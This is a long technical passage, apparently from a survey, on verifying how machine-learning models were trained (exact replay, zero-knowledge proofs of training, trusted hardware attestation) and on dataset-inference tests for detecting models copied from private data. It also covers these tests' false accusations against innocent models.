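The referee reaches the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but accepts a false result if all of them collude. Two providers who rent space in the same data centre could also make the same mistake. The client pays for at least two training runs, which may be reasonable for a small fine-tuning job. In an ownership dispute there is usually no second run, and an auditor would need the owner's data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

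A related protocol, *TAO* (2025), keeps a tolerance but makes it much smaller. It sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on rounding-error bounds and measured errors, and narrows disputes to a single operation. The tolerances let both parties use their normal fast software. A forger still has some room, but less than with one tolerance for many steps of training.

### A billion-weight run that outsiders can replay

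Gensyn has since used exact replay for a complete language model, Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps on 48 H100s, and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor can repeat a step on a Mac or an ordinary PC and should get the published hash. When engineering problems forced Gensyn to restart the run from saved checkpoints, it tested this early by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the original ones.

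Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same cluster. Donaghy and colleagues partly blame this for Open-1B's weak results, since it limited them to a tenth of the training data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

At the speeds they report, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to check a typical step and about 2.4 years to check the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers check individual steps. Somebody would have to assign those steps, because if volunteers picked at random and made 80,957 checks, as many as there are steps, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked. Those steps could include a backdoor, which a developer can plant with only a few examples. RepOps is also proprietary. If it contained a flaw, auditors who can't inspect it would reproduce the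 flaw and still get a perfect match.

### Proving the arithmetic instead of repeating it

Whoever replays a run sees its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training hides both, and the verifier re-runs nothing.

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues describe a proof that a stated algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed model. For a neural network, the prover shows for each training step that the committed weights $W_{t+1}$ follow from the committed weights $W_t$ and a committed batch by the update rule.

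In the one-weight model used earlier, *w* starts at 1 and the example is *x* = 2 with correct answer 6. The prover commits to *w*, *x*, the answer, the prediction *p* = 2, the gradient *g* = −16 and the new weight *w*′ = 1.8. They then prove three equations without revealing any of these values:

$$p = wx, \qquad g = 2x(p - 6), \qquad w' = w - 0.05\,g$$

The 6 here stands for the committed answer. A large network has billions of such equations for every step, so the prover combines them into polynomials to spare the verifier from checking them one by one. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at three points at most. If the verifier picks a point at random from about 2<sup>254</sup> possibilities, a false claim about polynomials of that degree passes with probability at most about 3 in 2<sup>254</sup>.

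The prover therefore does most of the computation. The cryptography works on whole numbers, so the prover has to convert every weight and separately prove the rounding after each multiplication. Functions such as exponentials have no simple equation, so the prover shows that each result appears in a public table. The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values, and many proof systems need all of them in memory at once. Garg and colleagues mention an earlier attempt at a linear model that ran out of memory with 2,000 data points.

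Their own test used logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no answer, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second. The proof took 70 minutes, excluding an untimed preparatory phase. Verification took about 27 seconds, so a verifier who was allowed to see the data would have finished sooner by retraining the model. The proof is therefore useful only if the data or the model has to stay secret.

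Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended proofs of training to a real neural network with a system called Kaizen. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so the last proof covers the entire run and stays the same size however long training lasts. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, did the same for a recurrent network, which processes text one character at a time. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled much larger models by proving only LoRA, a less compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

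| Work | Model | Prover's time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB | 27 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 s per step | 0.165 MB | 0.02 s |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA on a language model, 13 billion weights | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |

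Proving 78,000 steps would take more than three years at Kaizen's speed and nine weeks at SUMMER's. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights, which would reduce the time to less than a day, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

The zkLoRA figures look better than they are because each step used a single training example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, whose proof also covers only the small added matrices, reports that proving a step on 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 seconds. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can verify it in 0.18 seconds. Proving an epoch of 10,000 steps would take about two days, which a company might accept for a valuable medical or financial model.

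*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that the final model is close to the optimum for its data, instead of proving the training steps. The work of proving therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. This method suits regression, which has a single best solution, but not deep networks.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove only how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to verify. Despite the method's name, the proof is not evidence of who trained the model, since anyone who stole the weights could produce the same proof. It does stop a developer from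 answering an auditor's questions with a different model.

### What a correct proof can leave out

A thief could commit to stolen weights as the starting point and prove one genuine training step. The proof would be valid, and the verifier couldn't run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the starting weights because the proof hides them. The proof therefore also has to cover how the prover generated those weights, for example from a public seed.

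Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the developer's chips perform, because of the conversion to whole numbers. If a developer trains normally and then proves the whole-number version, the proof covers the training history of a similar model, not the one they trained. For the proof to apply to the released model, they would have to release the whole-number version.

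*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training method, which is often a trade secret, does not stay private because the verifier's procedure contains it.

### A signature from the chip

Secure hardware replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

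Training on secure hardware needs signatures from two chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an Intel processor signs a report on the software and an Nvidia GPU supplies a report on itself. The GPU releases its encryption keys for the session only after both reports pass verification.

The hash covers the software the machine loads at launch, but not the data the program reads later. The program therefore has to hash the dataset, settings and final weights itself and tie those hashes to the signed report. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a system for attesting such properties of models and datasets. In a test that trained GPT-2 on an H100 in secure mode, measuring and signing added at most 5.6% to the running time. Signing took about a second, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports 1.2 seconds on a newer H200.

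Attestation establishes only which program ran, so a verifier still has to read that program and look for a hidden pull towards stolen weights.

Training across many chips is harder because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step, and the amount grows with the size of the model. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) identifies the encryption of this traffic as the bottleneck. Older GPUs have no secure mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for them that keeps the model and the checking program in a secure processor, lets an ordinary GPU compute the gradients, and recomputes a random sample of them. The method does not detect false gradients outside the sample.

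### When the prover owns the machine

Secure hardware was designed largely for cloud customers who don't trust the company that runs the server. In a proof of training, the prover may own the server and have unsupervised access to it for months, which makes physical attacks a much greater concern.

The H100 has weaknesses of this kind. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that neither its main memory nor the fast link between GPUs is encrypted, so secure training has to send traffic between GPUs through the host computer. Nvidia's next generation encrypts both the memory and the link. A verifier should therefore ask which chip signed the report and how the GPUs were connected.

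Stolen signing keys are a worse problem, because an attacker could use one to sign a report about training that never happened. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. A side-channel attack, which infers secrets from traces such as timing or memory use, can expose a key without anyone opening the chip. Researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel's SGX secure environments in 2018.

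A verifier can limit the damage from an extracted key by requiring the prover to publish each report with a trusted timestamp when training ends. Someone who extracts a key later then can't use it to backdate a report. Publication doesn't help if the prover had the key from the start.

The disguised program in the fast version of Liu and Sharma's training witness is probably easier to attack than a chip, but it doesn't make the verifier depend on one manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider such dependence a serious liability for international agreements, and estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to arrive.

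### The distance to frontier scale

The table compares these methods with the original proof-of-learning. The sizes are those of the largest models in the experiments described above.

| | Proof-of-learning | Exact replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | That forging a log takes as much work as training | The replay software; in a dispute, one honest party | Standard cryptographic assumptions | The manufacturer, its keys and the physical security of the chips |
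| Overhead for the prover | Mostly storage | 1.2 to 5 times the training time | Thousands of times the training time or more | A few per cent on one GPU; more across many |
| Cost to the verifier | Re-running a share of the steps, 15% in the worked example | One operation for a referee; a full second run for a challenger | Seconds or less | About a second, plus reading the program |
| Largest model | 24 million weights | 1.6 billion | 12 million for full training; 13 billion for LoRA | GPT-2, about 120 million |
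| What stays private | Only the data outside the re-run steps | Nothing from whoever replays the run | Data and weights | Data and weights |

Refereed replay suits a client who hires someone to fine-tune a model, since the client already has the data. A hospital that can't show its records to anyone would need secure hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof if the model is small enough.

Frontier models take far more computation to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Open-1B took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, roughly a ten-thousandth as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Cost is as much of an obstacle as scale, because a fivefold slowdown would add $400 million to a $100 million run. Developers could avoid most of that added cost by letting the verifier use identical chips.

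Complete zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at ten thousand times the original computation or more, so at the same prices, proving a $100 million training run would cost at least $1 trillion. Secure hardware is the closest to practical use, since the latest chips already encrypt the links between GPUs. But GPT-2 is more than 3,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1, and a test on one GPU gives little idea of the overhead on 16,000.

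Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a compromise they believe could be ready in about three years. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout training, the auditor's devices would record the traffic between machines, and the developer would produce zero-knowledge proofs only for steps the auditor picks. The proofs would cover the arithmetic the chips actually perform. The researchers estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for training a model the size of Llama 3.1, but nobody has built the system. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and leading developers rely on both. Like other schemes that check only a sample of steps, it would probably miss a single false one.

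## Testing a suspect model for knowledge of a private training set

Every method described so far depends on a log, proof or secure chip that the developer kept or ran. Someone who suspects that a stranger's model learned from their private data has none of these. Dataset inference needs only that data, similar data that nobody trained on, and a way to query the model.

In 2021, Maini and colleagues proposed a test for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. During training, the boundaries between regions move away from the training examples, because the loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the right classes. An example outside the training set doesn't push the boundaries away, so its prediction margin, the distance from the input to the nearest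 boundary, is smaller on average.

A copy made by extraction inherits part of this pattern. The original model's answers change at its boundaries, so a copy that reproduces those answers well has boundaries in roughly the same places. The test can therefore detect a copy whose builder never saw the private data, but it may miss one that reproduces the answers poorly.

### The procedure

The owner needs some private training examples and an equal number of held-out examples from the same distribution.

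1. Measure the prediction margins of both groups on the owner's own model.
2. Train a small network, the regressor, to tell the two groups apart by their margins.
3. Measure the margins of private and held-out examples on the suspect model, and let the regressor score them.
4. Run a one-sided t-test on the two sets of scores. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, return "stolen". Otherwise return "inconclusive".

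There are two ways to measure a margin. If a court gives the owner full access to the suspect model, the owner can use the first, which Maini and colleagues call MinGD. It follows the model's gradients to find the smallest change that moves an image into another class, taking up to 500 small steps for each target class. With ten classes and three ways of measuring distance, it produces 30 numbers per example.

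The other method, Blind Walk, needs only the model's labels. The owner picks a random pattern of noise and keeps adding it to the image until the label changes. If the model stops labeling a picture of a cat as "cat" at the seventh step, the distance covered in seven steps is one estimate of the image's margin. The walk stops after 50 steps if the label hasn't changed. Ten walks with each of three kinds of noise again give 30 numbers.

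Blind Walk usually works better than MinGD, even though MinGD finds the nearest boundary more accurately. The likely reason is that even training images have adversarial examples close by. Maini and colleagues picture these as small pits in otherwise safe ground. A gradient search finds the nearest pit, so it gives a short distance whether or not the model was trained on the image. Random walks mostly miss the pits and measure the distance to the boundary in a typical direction.

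The regressor has two layers and a simple loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -b \cdot g(x)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the score for example *x*, and *b* is 1 for held-out examples and −1 for private ones. Minimising this loss raises the scores of held-out examples and lowers those of private ones. The owner can train the regressor because they know which examples their own model saw. The method assumes the same differences in margin will appear in the suspect model, even if it has a different architecture.

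Suppose ten private examples get an average score of −0.6 on the suspect model and ten held-out examples get 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The difference is 1.0 and its standard error is about 0.36, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. If the averages differed by only 0.4, the p-value would be about 0.14 and the result inconclusive. Anyone implementing the test should check that it tests for lower scores on the private examples, because the 2021 paper swaps the labels of the two groups in one place.

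### Why many examples succeed where one fails

Maini and colleagues worked out the theory for a linear classifier. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The first group, *x*₁ = *y***u**, reveals the label perfectly. The second, *x*₂, consists of *D* random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², which have nothing to do with the label. The classifier computes

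$$f(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$$

and answers with the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero, and it sees each of *m* training examples once, with a learning rate of 1. Each step adds *y* times the example to the weights, so training ends with

$$w_1 = m\mathbf{u}, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y^{(i)} x_2^{(i)}$$

The second set of weights is a sum of useless noise, and it contains the noise of every training example.

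The margin of an example is *y* · *f*(*x*). The informative features contribute the same amount for every example, whether or not it was in the training set. For a new example, the noise features contribute zero on average, because its noise is unrelated to the noise stored in *w*₂. A training example meets its own noise there. Multiplying its *D* random numbers by themselves and adding up the squares gives *D*σ² on average, so

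$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y f(x)] = D\sigma^2$$

A single example is hard to judge because *w*₂ also contains the noise of all the others. This noise gives the margin a standard deviation of about √(*mD*) · σ², which grows with the size of the training set while the gap stays the same. In the paper's example, *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000. If σ² = 1, the gap is 900 and the standard deviation is about 6,700, so an example with a large margin is only slightly more likely to come from the training set than from outside it.

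The paper gives these probabilities of a correct decision, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*:

$$P_{\text{membership}} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{dataset}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For membership inference, the formula gives Φ(0.095), or about 54%, but the paper prints 0.526. The formula calculates the probability that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new one. Someone who sees one example and applies the best possible cut-off is right 52.7% of the time, which is probably where the printed figure comes from. Both results are only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

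Dataset inference compares averages over groups of examples. With 50,000 examples in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to √(2*D*) · σ², or about 42, while the gap is still 900. A cut-off halfway between 0 and 900 is more than ten standard deviations from either, so the test gives the wrong answer about once in 10<sup>26</sup> cases.

The theorem makes the success rate independent of the size of the training set, but only because it averages over the whole of that set. An owner would rather reveal a few dozen examples. If they reveal *n*, the same calculation gives a success rate of

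$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{Dn}{8m}}\right)$$

With 50 examples, that is 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 2,400 examples. The theory explains why pooling examples helps, but not why ten or twenty were enough in the experiments. Deep networks presumably memorise their training data more strongly than this linear model does.

Judging whether a single example was in the training data remains unreliable. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) report in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* that most membership tests perform close to chance on large generative models when the comparison data is unbiased.

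### Results by type of theft

Maini and colleagues trained large image classifiers as the owner's models and then stole them in six ways. To imitate a thief with query access, they labelled 500,000 images from another collection with the owner's model and trained a smaller network on the answers. They did this once with only the top label for each image and once with the probabilities of all classes. A thief with the private data either distilled the owner's model on it or used it to train a different architecture from scratch. A thief with the weights either fine-tuned them for five epochs or used data-free distillation, which trains a new model on synthetic images alone. They included data-free distillation as a deliberate attempt to evade the test.

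The table gives the results with 10 private examples. Each cell lists the effect size (the average held-out score minus the average private score), then the p-value. Small p-values are rounded to the nearest power of ten. The regressor's design suggests that scores run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible effect would be 2.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD |
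|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | 1.82 (10<sup>−42</sup>) | 0.84 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | 1.97 (10<sup>−44</sup>) | 1.22 (10<sup>−16</sup>) |
| Distilled on the private data | 0.78 (10<sup>−5</sup>) | 0.59 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | 1.10 (10<sup>−5</sup>) | 0.36 (10<sup>−2</sup>) |
| New architecture, private data | 1.40 (10<sup>−10</sup>) | 0.65 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | 1.47 (10<sup>−14</sup>) | 1.02 (10<sup>−6</sup>) |
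| Fine-tuned from the weights | 1.84 (10<sup>−27</sup>) | 0.83 (10<sup>−5</sup>) | 1.42 (10<sup>−10</sup>) | 1.05 (10<sup>−7</sup>) |
| Data-free distillation | 0.41 (10<sup>−2</sup>) | 0.37 (10<sup>−2</sup>) | 0.41 (10<sup>−2</sup>) | 0.47 (10<sup>−2</sup>) |
| Extracted, all probabilities | 1.05 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | 0.56 (10<sup>−3</sup>) | 0.18 (10<sup>−1</sup>) | 0.39 (10<sup>−2</sup>) |
| Extracted, labels only | 1.01 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | 0.48 (10<sup>−3</sup>) | 0.11 (10<sup>−1</sup>) | 0.27 (10<sup>−2</sup>) |
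| Independent model | −0.40 (0.68) | 0.10 (1) | −1.79 (1) | −0.24 (0.55) |

The test gave the clearest evidence when the data or the weights had been stolen. Fine-tuning can remove a watermark, but on CIFAR-10 it barely reduced the measured effect. Data-free distillation was harder to detect but still produced p-values of about 0.01.

The weak results are for extracted copies of the CIFAR-100 model. With Blind Walk, copies trained on the model's labels had an effect size of only 0.11 and a p-value of about 0.1, which is inconclusive, and copies trained on its full probabilities gave similar results. This is a serious weakness, because an owner who suspects that a rival copied a model through its interface can often only query the rival's model. The choice of query images may partly explain the weak results. The experimenters picked the images that most resembled CIFAR-10 and used them for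 CIFAR-100 as well, so the thief probably learned less about many of the 100 classes. An owner with full access to the suspect model would do better, since MinGD lowered the p-value to about 0.01.

Testing more examples also strengthens the evidence. Under most of the attacks, fewer than 50 private examples, and often about 20, were enough for a p-value of 0.01. For the CIFAR-100 copy made from probabilities, switching to MinGD cut the number needed from 40 to 20. With 30 walks per example, testing 100 examples took fewer than 30,000 queries, or about ten steps per walk. For most types of theft, 10 walks per example worked as well as 30, which cuts the number of queries by about two thirds.

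An owner shouldn't expect p-values this small from a single test on 10 examples. Maini and colleagues ran each test 100 times on fresh random draws, which could use up to 1,000 private examples, and combined the p-values with a harmonic mean. This is a recognised way to combine dependent tests, but the smallest p-values dominate the result. If 99 draws gave a p-value of 0.5 and one gave 0.0001, the harmonic mean would be about 0.01. In one control test, an honest competitor's model had a negative effect, which would give a p-value above 0.5 in a single one-sided test, but its combined p-value was 0.31. The effect sizes are a better guide to what one test would find.

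On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the test detected every type of theft using 10 examples, with p-values from about 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup>. This included a copy that the thief extracted by querying the model with only random noise. That copy still classified 90.2% of the test images correctly. The experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection, used three published models and treated one as the owner's. The test detected that the other two, AlexNet and Inception V3, had been trained on the same images, with p-values of about 10<sup>−3</sup> or less. The experiment didn't include extraction, because in 2021 nobody had shown a practical way to copy a classifier of that size.

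A thief may also mix stolen data with their own. In another SVHN experiment the competitor trained on a large collection of their own plus a share of the owner's data:

| Share of the owner's data used | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.57 | 0.003 |

The test detected the use of 30% of the data almost as easily as the use of all of it, so a court can't infer from the p-value how much of the data was used. The amount matters in US copyright law because a fair-use defence depends partly on how much of a work the defendant used. Łapacz and colleagues have therefore developed a method for image generators that directly estimates the share of the data used.

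The main comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN each had one independent model as a control, and the ImageNet comparison had none. The test flagged none of the three controls, but three models are too few to estimate reliably how often it flags innocent developers' models.

### Models that output vectors instead of labels

The 2021 procedure can't test an encoder, a model that turns an input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Other developers build on these representations, for example by training a small classifier on them. An encoder usually learns from unlabelled data by self-supervised training, so there are no boundaries between classes and no margins to measure. In contrastive learning, a common form of this training, the encoder learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of one image and different representations to different images. Encoders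 also memorise less than classifiers do, partly because they rarely see the same version of an image twice.

Papernot's group adapted the test, as Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*. They replaced the margin with a measure of how typical a representation is. The tester splits the private training data into two parts, A and B, runs part B through the suspect encoder, and fits a Gaussian mixture model to the representations that come out. This model describes where the representations *h* cluster as a sum of *K* bell-shaped clouds:

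$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each cloud has a centre μ, a shape Σ and a share π of the total. The tester then runs part A and a held-out set through the same encoder and computes each set's average log-likelihood, which measures how well its representations fit the clouds.

If the encoder learned from the private data, including both A and B, then A should fit the clouds better than the held-out set does. An independent encoder learned from none of the three sets, so A and the held-out set should fit about equally well. A one-sided t-test decides whether A fits better. As before, the result is "stolen" or "inconclusive".

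In a simplified case, each representation is a single number and there is one cloud, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood of a value *h* is then −0.92 − *h*²/2. If the examples in A are at 0.5 and −0.5 and the held-out examples are at 1.5 and −1.5, the average log-likelihood is −1.04 for A and −2.04 for the held-out examples. Real encoders output 512 or 2,048 numbers, and the difference for any one example is tiny.

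The test therefore takes much more data than the one for classifiers. For CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and colleagues used half of the 50,000 training images to fit 10 clouds. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 images to fit 50 clouds and another 100,000 for the comparison. Few owners would show that much private data to an opponent, so under the protocol they give it to a trusted arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency.

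The arbitrator must also make sure that the private and held-out data come from the same distribution, by pooling them and splitting them at random. This was necessary for SVHN, whose standard training and test images differ. The split has to happen before the owner trains the model, so an arbitrator who arrives after a dispute has begun can only examine how the owner made it.

The next table gives p-values for three owners' encoders and copies of them. The thief sent up to 50,000 queries to the first two encoders and up to 250,000 to the ImageNet one. STL-10 is another collection of everyday images.

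| Encoder tested | Owner's data: CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 6 × 10<sup>−82</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−125</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Copy made with SVHN queries | 0.04 | 6 × 10<sup>−41</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Copy made with CIFAR-10 queries | 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Copy made with STL-10 queries | 0.01 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
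| Copy made with ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.01 | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Two independent encoders | 0.37 and 0.30 | 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.08 and 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the test flagged every copy and no independent encoder. The results closest to the threshold were a copy at 0.04 and an independent encoder at 0.08. The copies were easiest to detect when the thief's queries came from the owner's training set.

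A thief who makes few queries may escape detection but gets a poor copy. The table below covers copies of the ImageNet encoder made with SVHN queries. To measure their quality, Dziedzic and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each copy's representations and tested it on CIFAR-10, where the original encoder reached 90.3%.

| Queries | Accuracy of the copy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42.0% | 0.12 |
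| 10,000 | 60.8% | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | 73.3% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 76.3% | 0.002 |
| 250,000 | 77.1% | 0.0003 |

In this series, the test began to detect the copies at about the point where they became useful. Other series were more erratic. With CIFAR-10 queries, the p-value was 9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> at 10,000 queries but 0.09 at 30,000. The paper also gives two very different p-values, 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−17</sup>, for what appears to be the same copy of the SVHN encoder. The exact size of these p-values therefore deserves little weight.

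Thieves can disguise an encoder by shuffling the numbers in each representation, adding zeros or rescaling, none of which makes it much less useful. The test still flagged these disguised copies, which makes sense because the tester fits the clouds to the suspect encoder's own output and never compares it with the output of the owner's encoder. Further training was more effective at hiding a copy of the SVHN encoder, which was still detectable after 10 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 images but not after 25.

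Comparing the representations directly would be simpler, and Dziedzic and colleagues tried this to judge the quality of copies. The average cosine similarity between an undisguised copy's representations and the original's ranged from 0.39 to 0.95, while for independent encoders it was close to zero. But shuffling the numbers in a copy's representations also brought its similarity down to almost zero. Shuffling did not have this effect on a score based on mutual information, but on SVHN that score was 0.90 for independent encoders and 0.94 to 0.96 for copies, too small a gap to support an accusation.

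### Retests of the encoder method

Xie, Song and colleagues at Zhejiang University got much worse results from the encoder test in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025). They applied it to encoders trained directly on the disputed data, which should be easier to detect than copies. On CIFAR-10, the test detected 20% of them. It produced no false positives, even for encoders trained on the other half of the same dataset. But it missed all ten public encoders trained on ImageNet, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.99.

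The two groups' findings conflict. Both tested an ImageNet encoder with the same architecture and training method, SimSiam, but Dziedzic and colleagues got a p-value of 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, while Xie and colleagues got 0.56. Xie's group attribute their result to redundant information in long representations, but that doesn't explain why the test worked for Dziedzic's group. One possible reason is that Dziedzic's group tuned their settings on the owner's encoder, while Xie's group assumed an accuser who has a dataset but no encoder. If so, the test may work better for a company that suspects someone copied its encoder than for a photographer who suspects someone trained on their pictures.

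Xie and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Their appendix lists identical p-values for CIFAR-10 and a second dataset, so at least one of those tables is wrong, though the CIFAR-10 p-values match the detection rate they report.

Their own test relies on the fact that contrastive learning rewards an encoder for giving similar representations to altered versions of the same image. These representations are more similar for images the encoder trained on than for new ones. The tester measures this gap on the suspect encoder and compares it with the gap on an encoder they trained without the disputed data. The test made no errors on CIFAR-10 and recognised all ten ImageNet encoders using 0.1% of the images. A check took 293 seconds, compared with 10,014 for the older test, which has to process the whole dataset.

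But the new test doesn't work well on masked models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image or a text. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes a test for these models. The tester hides 75% of each image and trains a small network to reconstruct the missing parts of the suspect model's representation. This is easier for images the suspect model trained on. The test correctly classified every masked model in the paper's main comparison, where the 2022 method detected none of those trained on the disputed data. An accuser who doesn't know how a rival's encoder was trained may therefore have to try several tests, and should correct the p-values for the number tried.

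## When the test accuses the innocent or misses a copy

Dataset inference cleared every independent model in the 2021 experiments, but at least one of those comparisons was too easy. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that Maini and colleagues had trained the independent CIFAR-10 model on the same held-out images they used to fit the regressor. An honest competitor's model would have seen neither those images nor the private ones. Training on the held-out images would give the model wider margins on them than on the private images, which is the reverse of what the test looks for. This probably explains why the model's effect size was −0.40 rather than about zero.

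To imitate such a competitor, Szyller and colleagues divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and the competitor's on the other, and kept the standard test images as the held-out set. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs, with 10 private examples.

| Model tested | CIFAR-10 effect | p-value | CIFAR-100 effect | p-value |
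|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | 1.62 | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 1.80 | 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| The competitor's, trained on the other half | 1.14 | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.32 | 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| Trained on the held-out images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The test declared the competitor's model stolen on both datasets. Revealing more private examples, up to 100, only made the false verdict firmer.

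A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured innocent models and real copies on the same scale. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring innocent model had a normalised effect of 90%, while the lowest-scoring copy had 73%. The innocent model also scored higher on ten classes of ImageNet (77% to 63%) and on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs (20% to 8%). Any threshold low enough to catch all the copies would therefore also flag an innocent model.

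The test can also wrongly flag a model as a copy when the two models have different architectures. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, had already trained a ResNet and a VGG network on separate halves of CIFAR-10. The test flagged each as a copy of the other, with p-values of 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>.

*Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the separate halves, and the results were worse. The p-values fell to 10<sup>−48</sup> and 10<sup>−28</sup>, about as small as those for an owner's own model in 2021. The test even wrongly flagged a model fine-tuned on noisy pictures, which classified only 64% of images correctly. Both papers promote a competing method, but their findings agree with those of Szyller and colleagues, who had none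 to promote. The fine-tuning result is more worrying in practice because so many developers start from an existing model.

### Two theories of the error

Szyller and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations. The first uses the linear classifier from the previous section, with *m* training examples and *D* noise features. If the owner reveals *k* private examples and sets the cut-off halfway between the gaps expected on innocent and stolen models, the false positive rate is one minus the success rate given there:

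$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

With *D* = 10, *m* = 50,000 and *k* = 10,000, the numerator is about 316 and the denominator about 632, so the rate is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 0.309. An owner who revealed a fifth of the training set would still accuse 31% of innocent developers. The rate is 49% if the owner reveals 10 examples and 13% if the owner reveals all 50,000.

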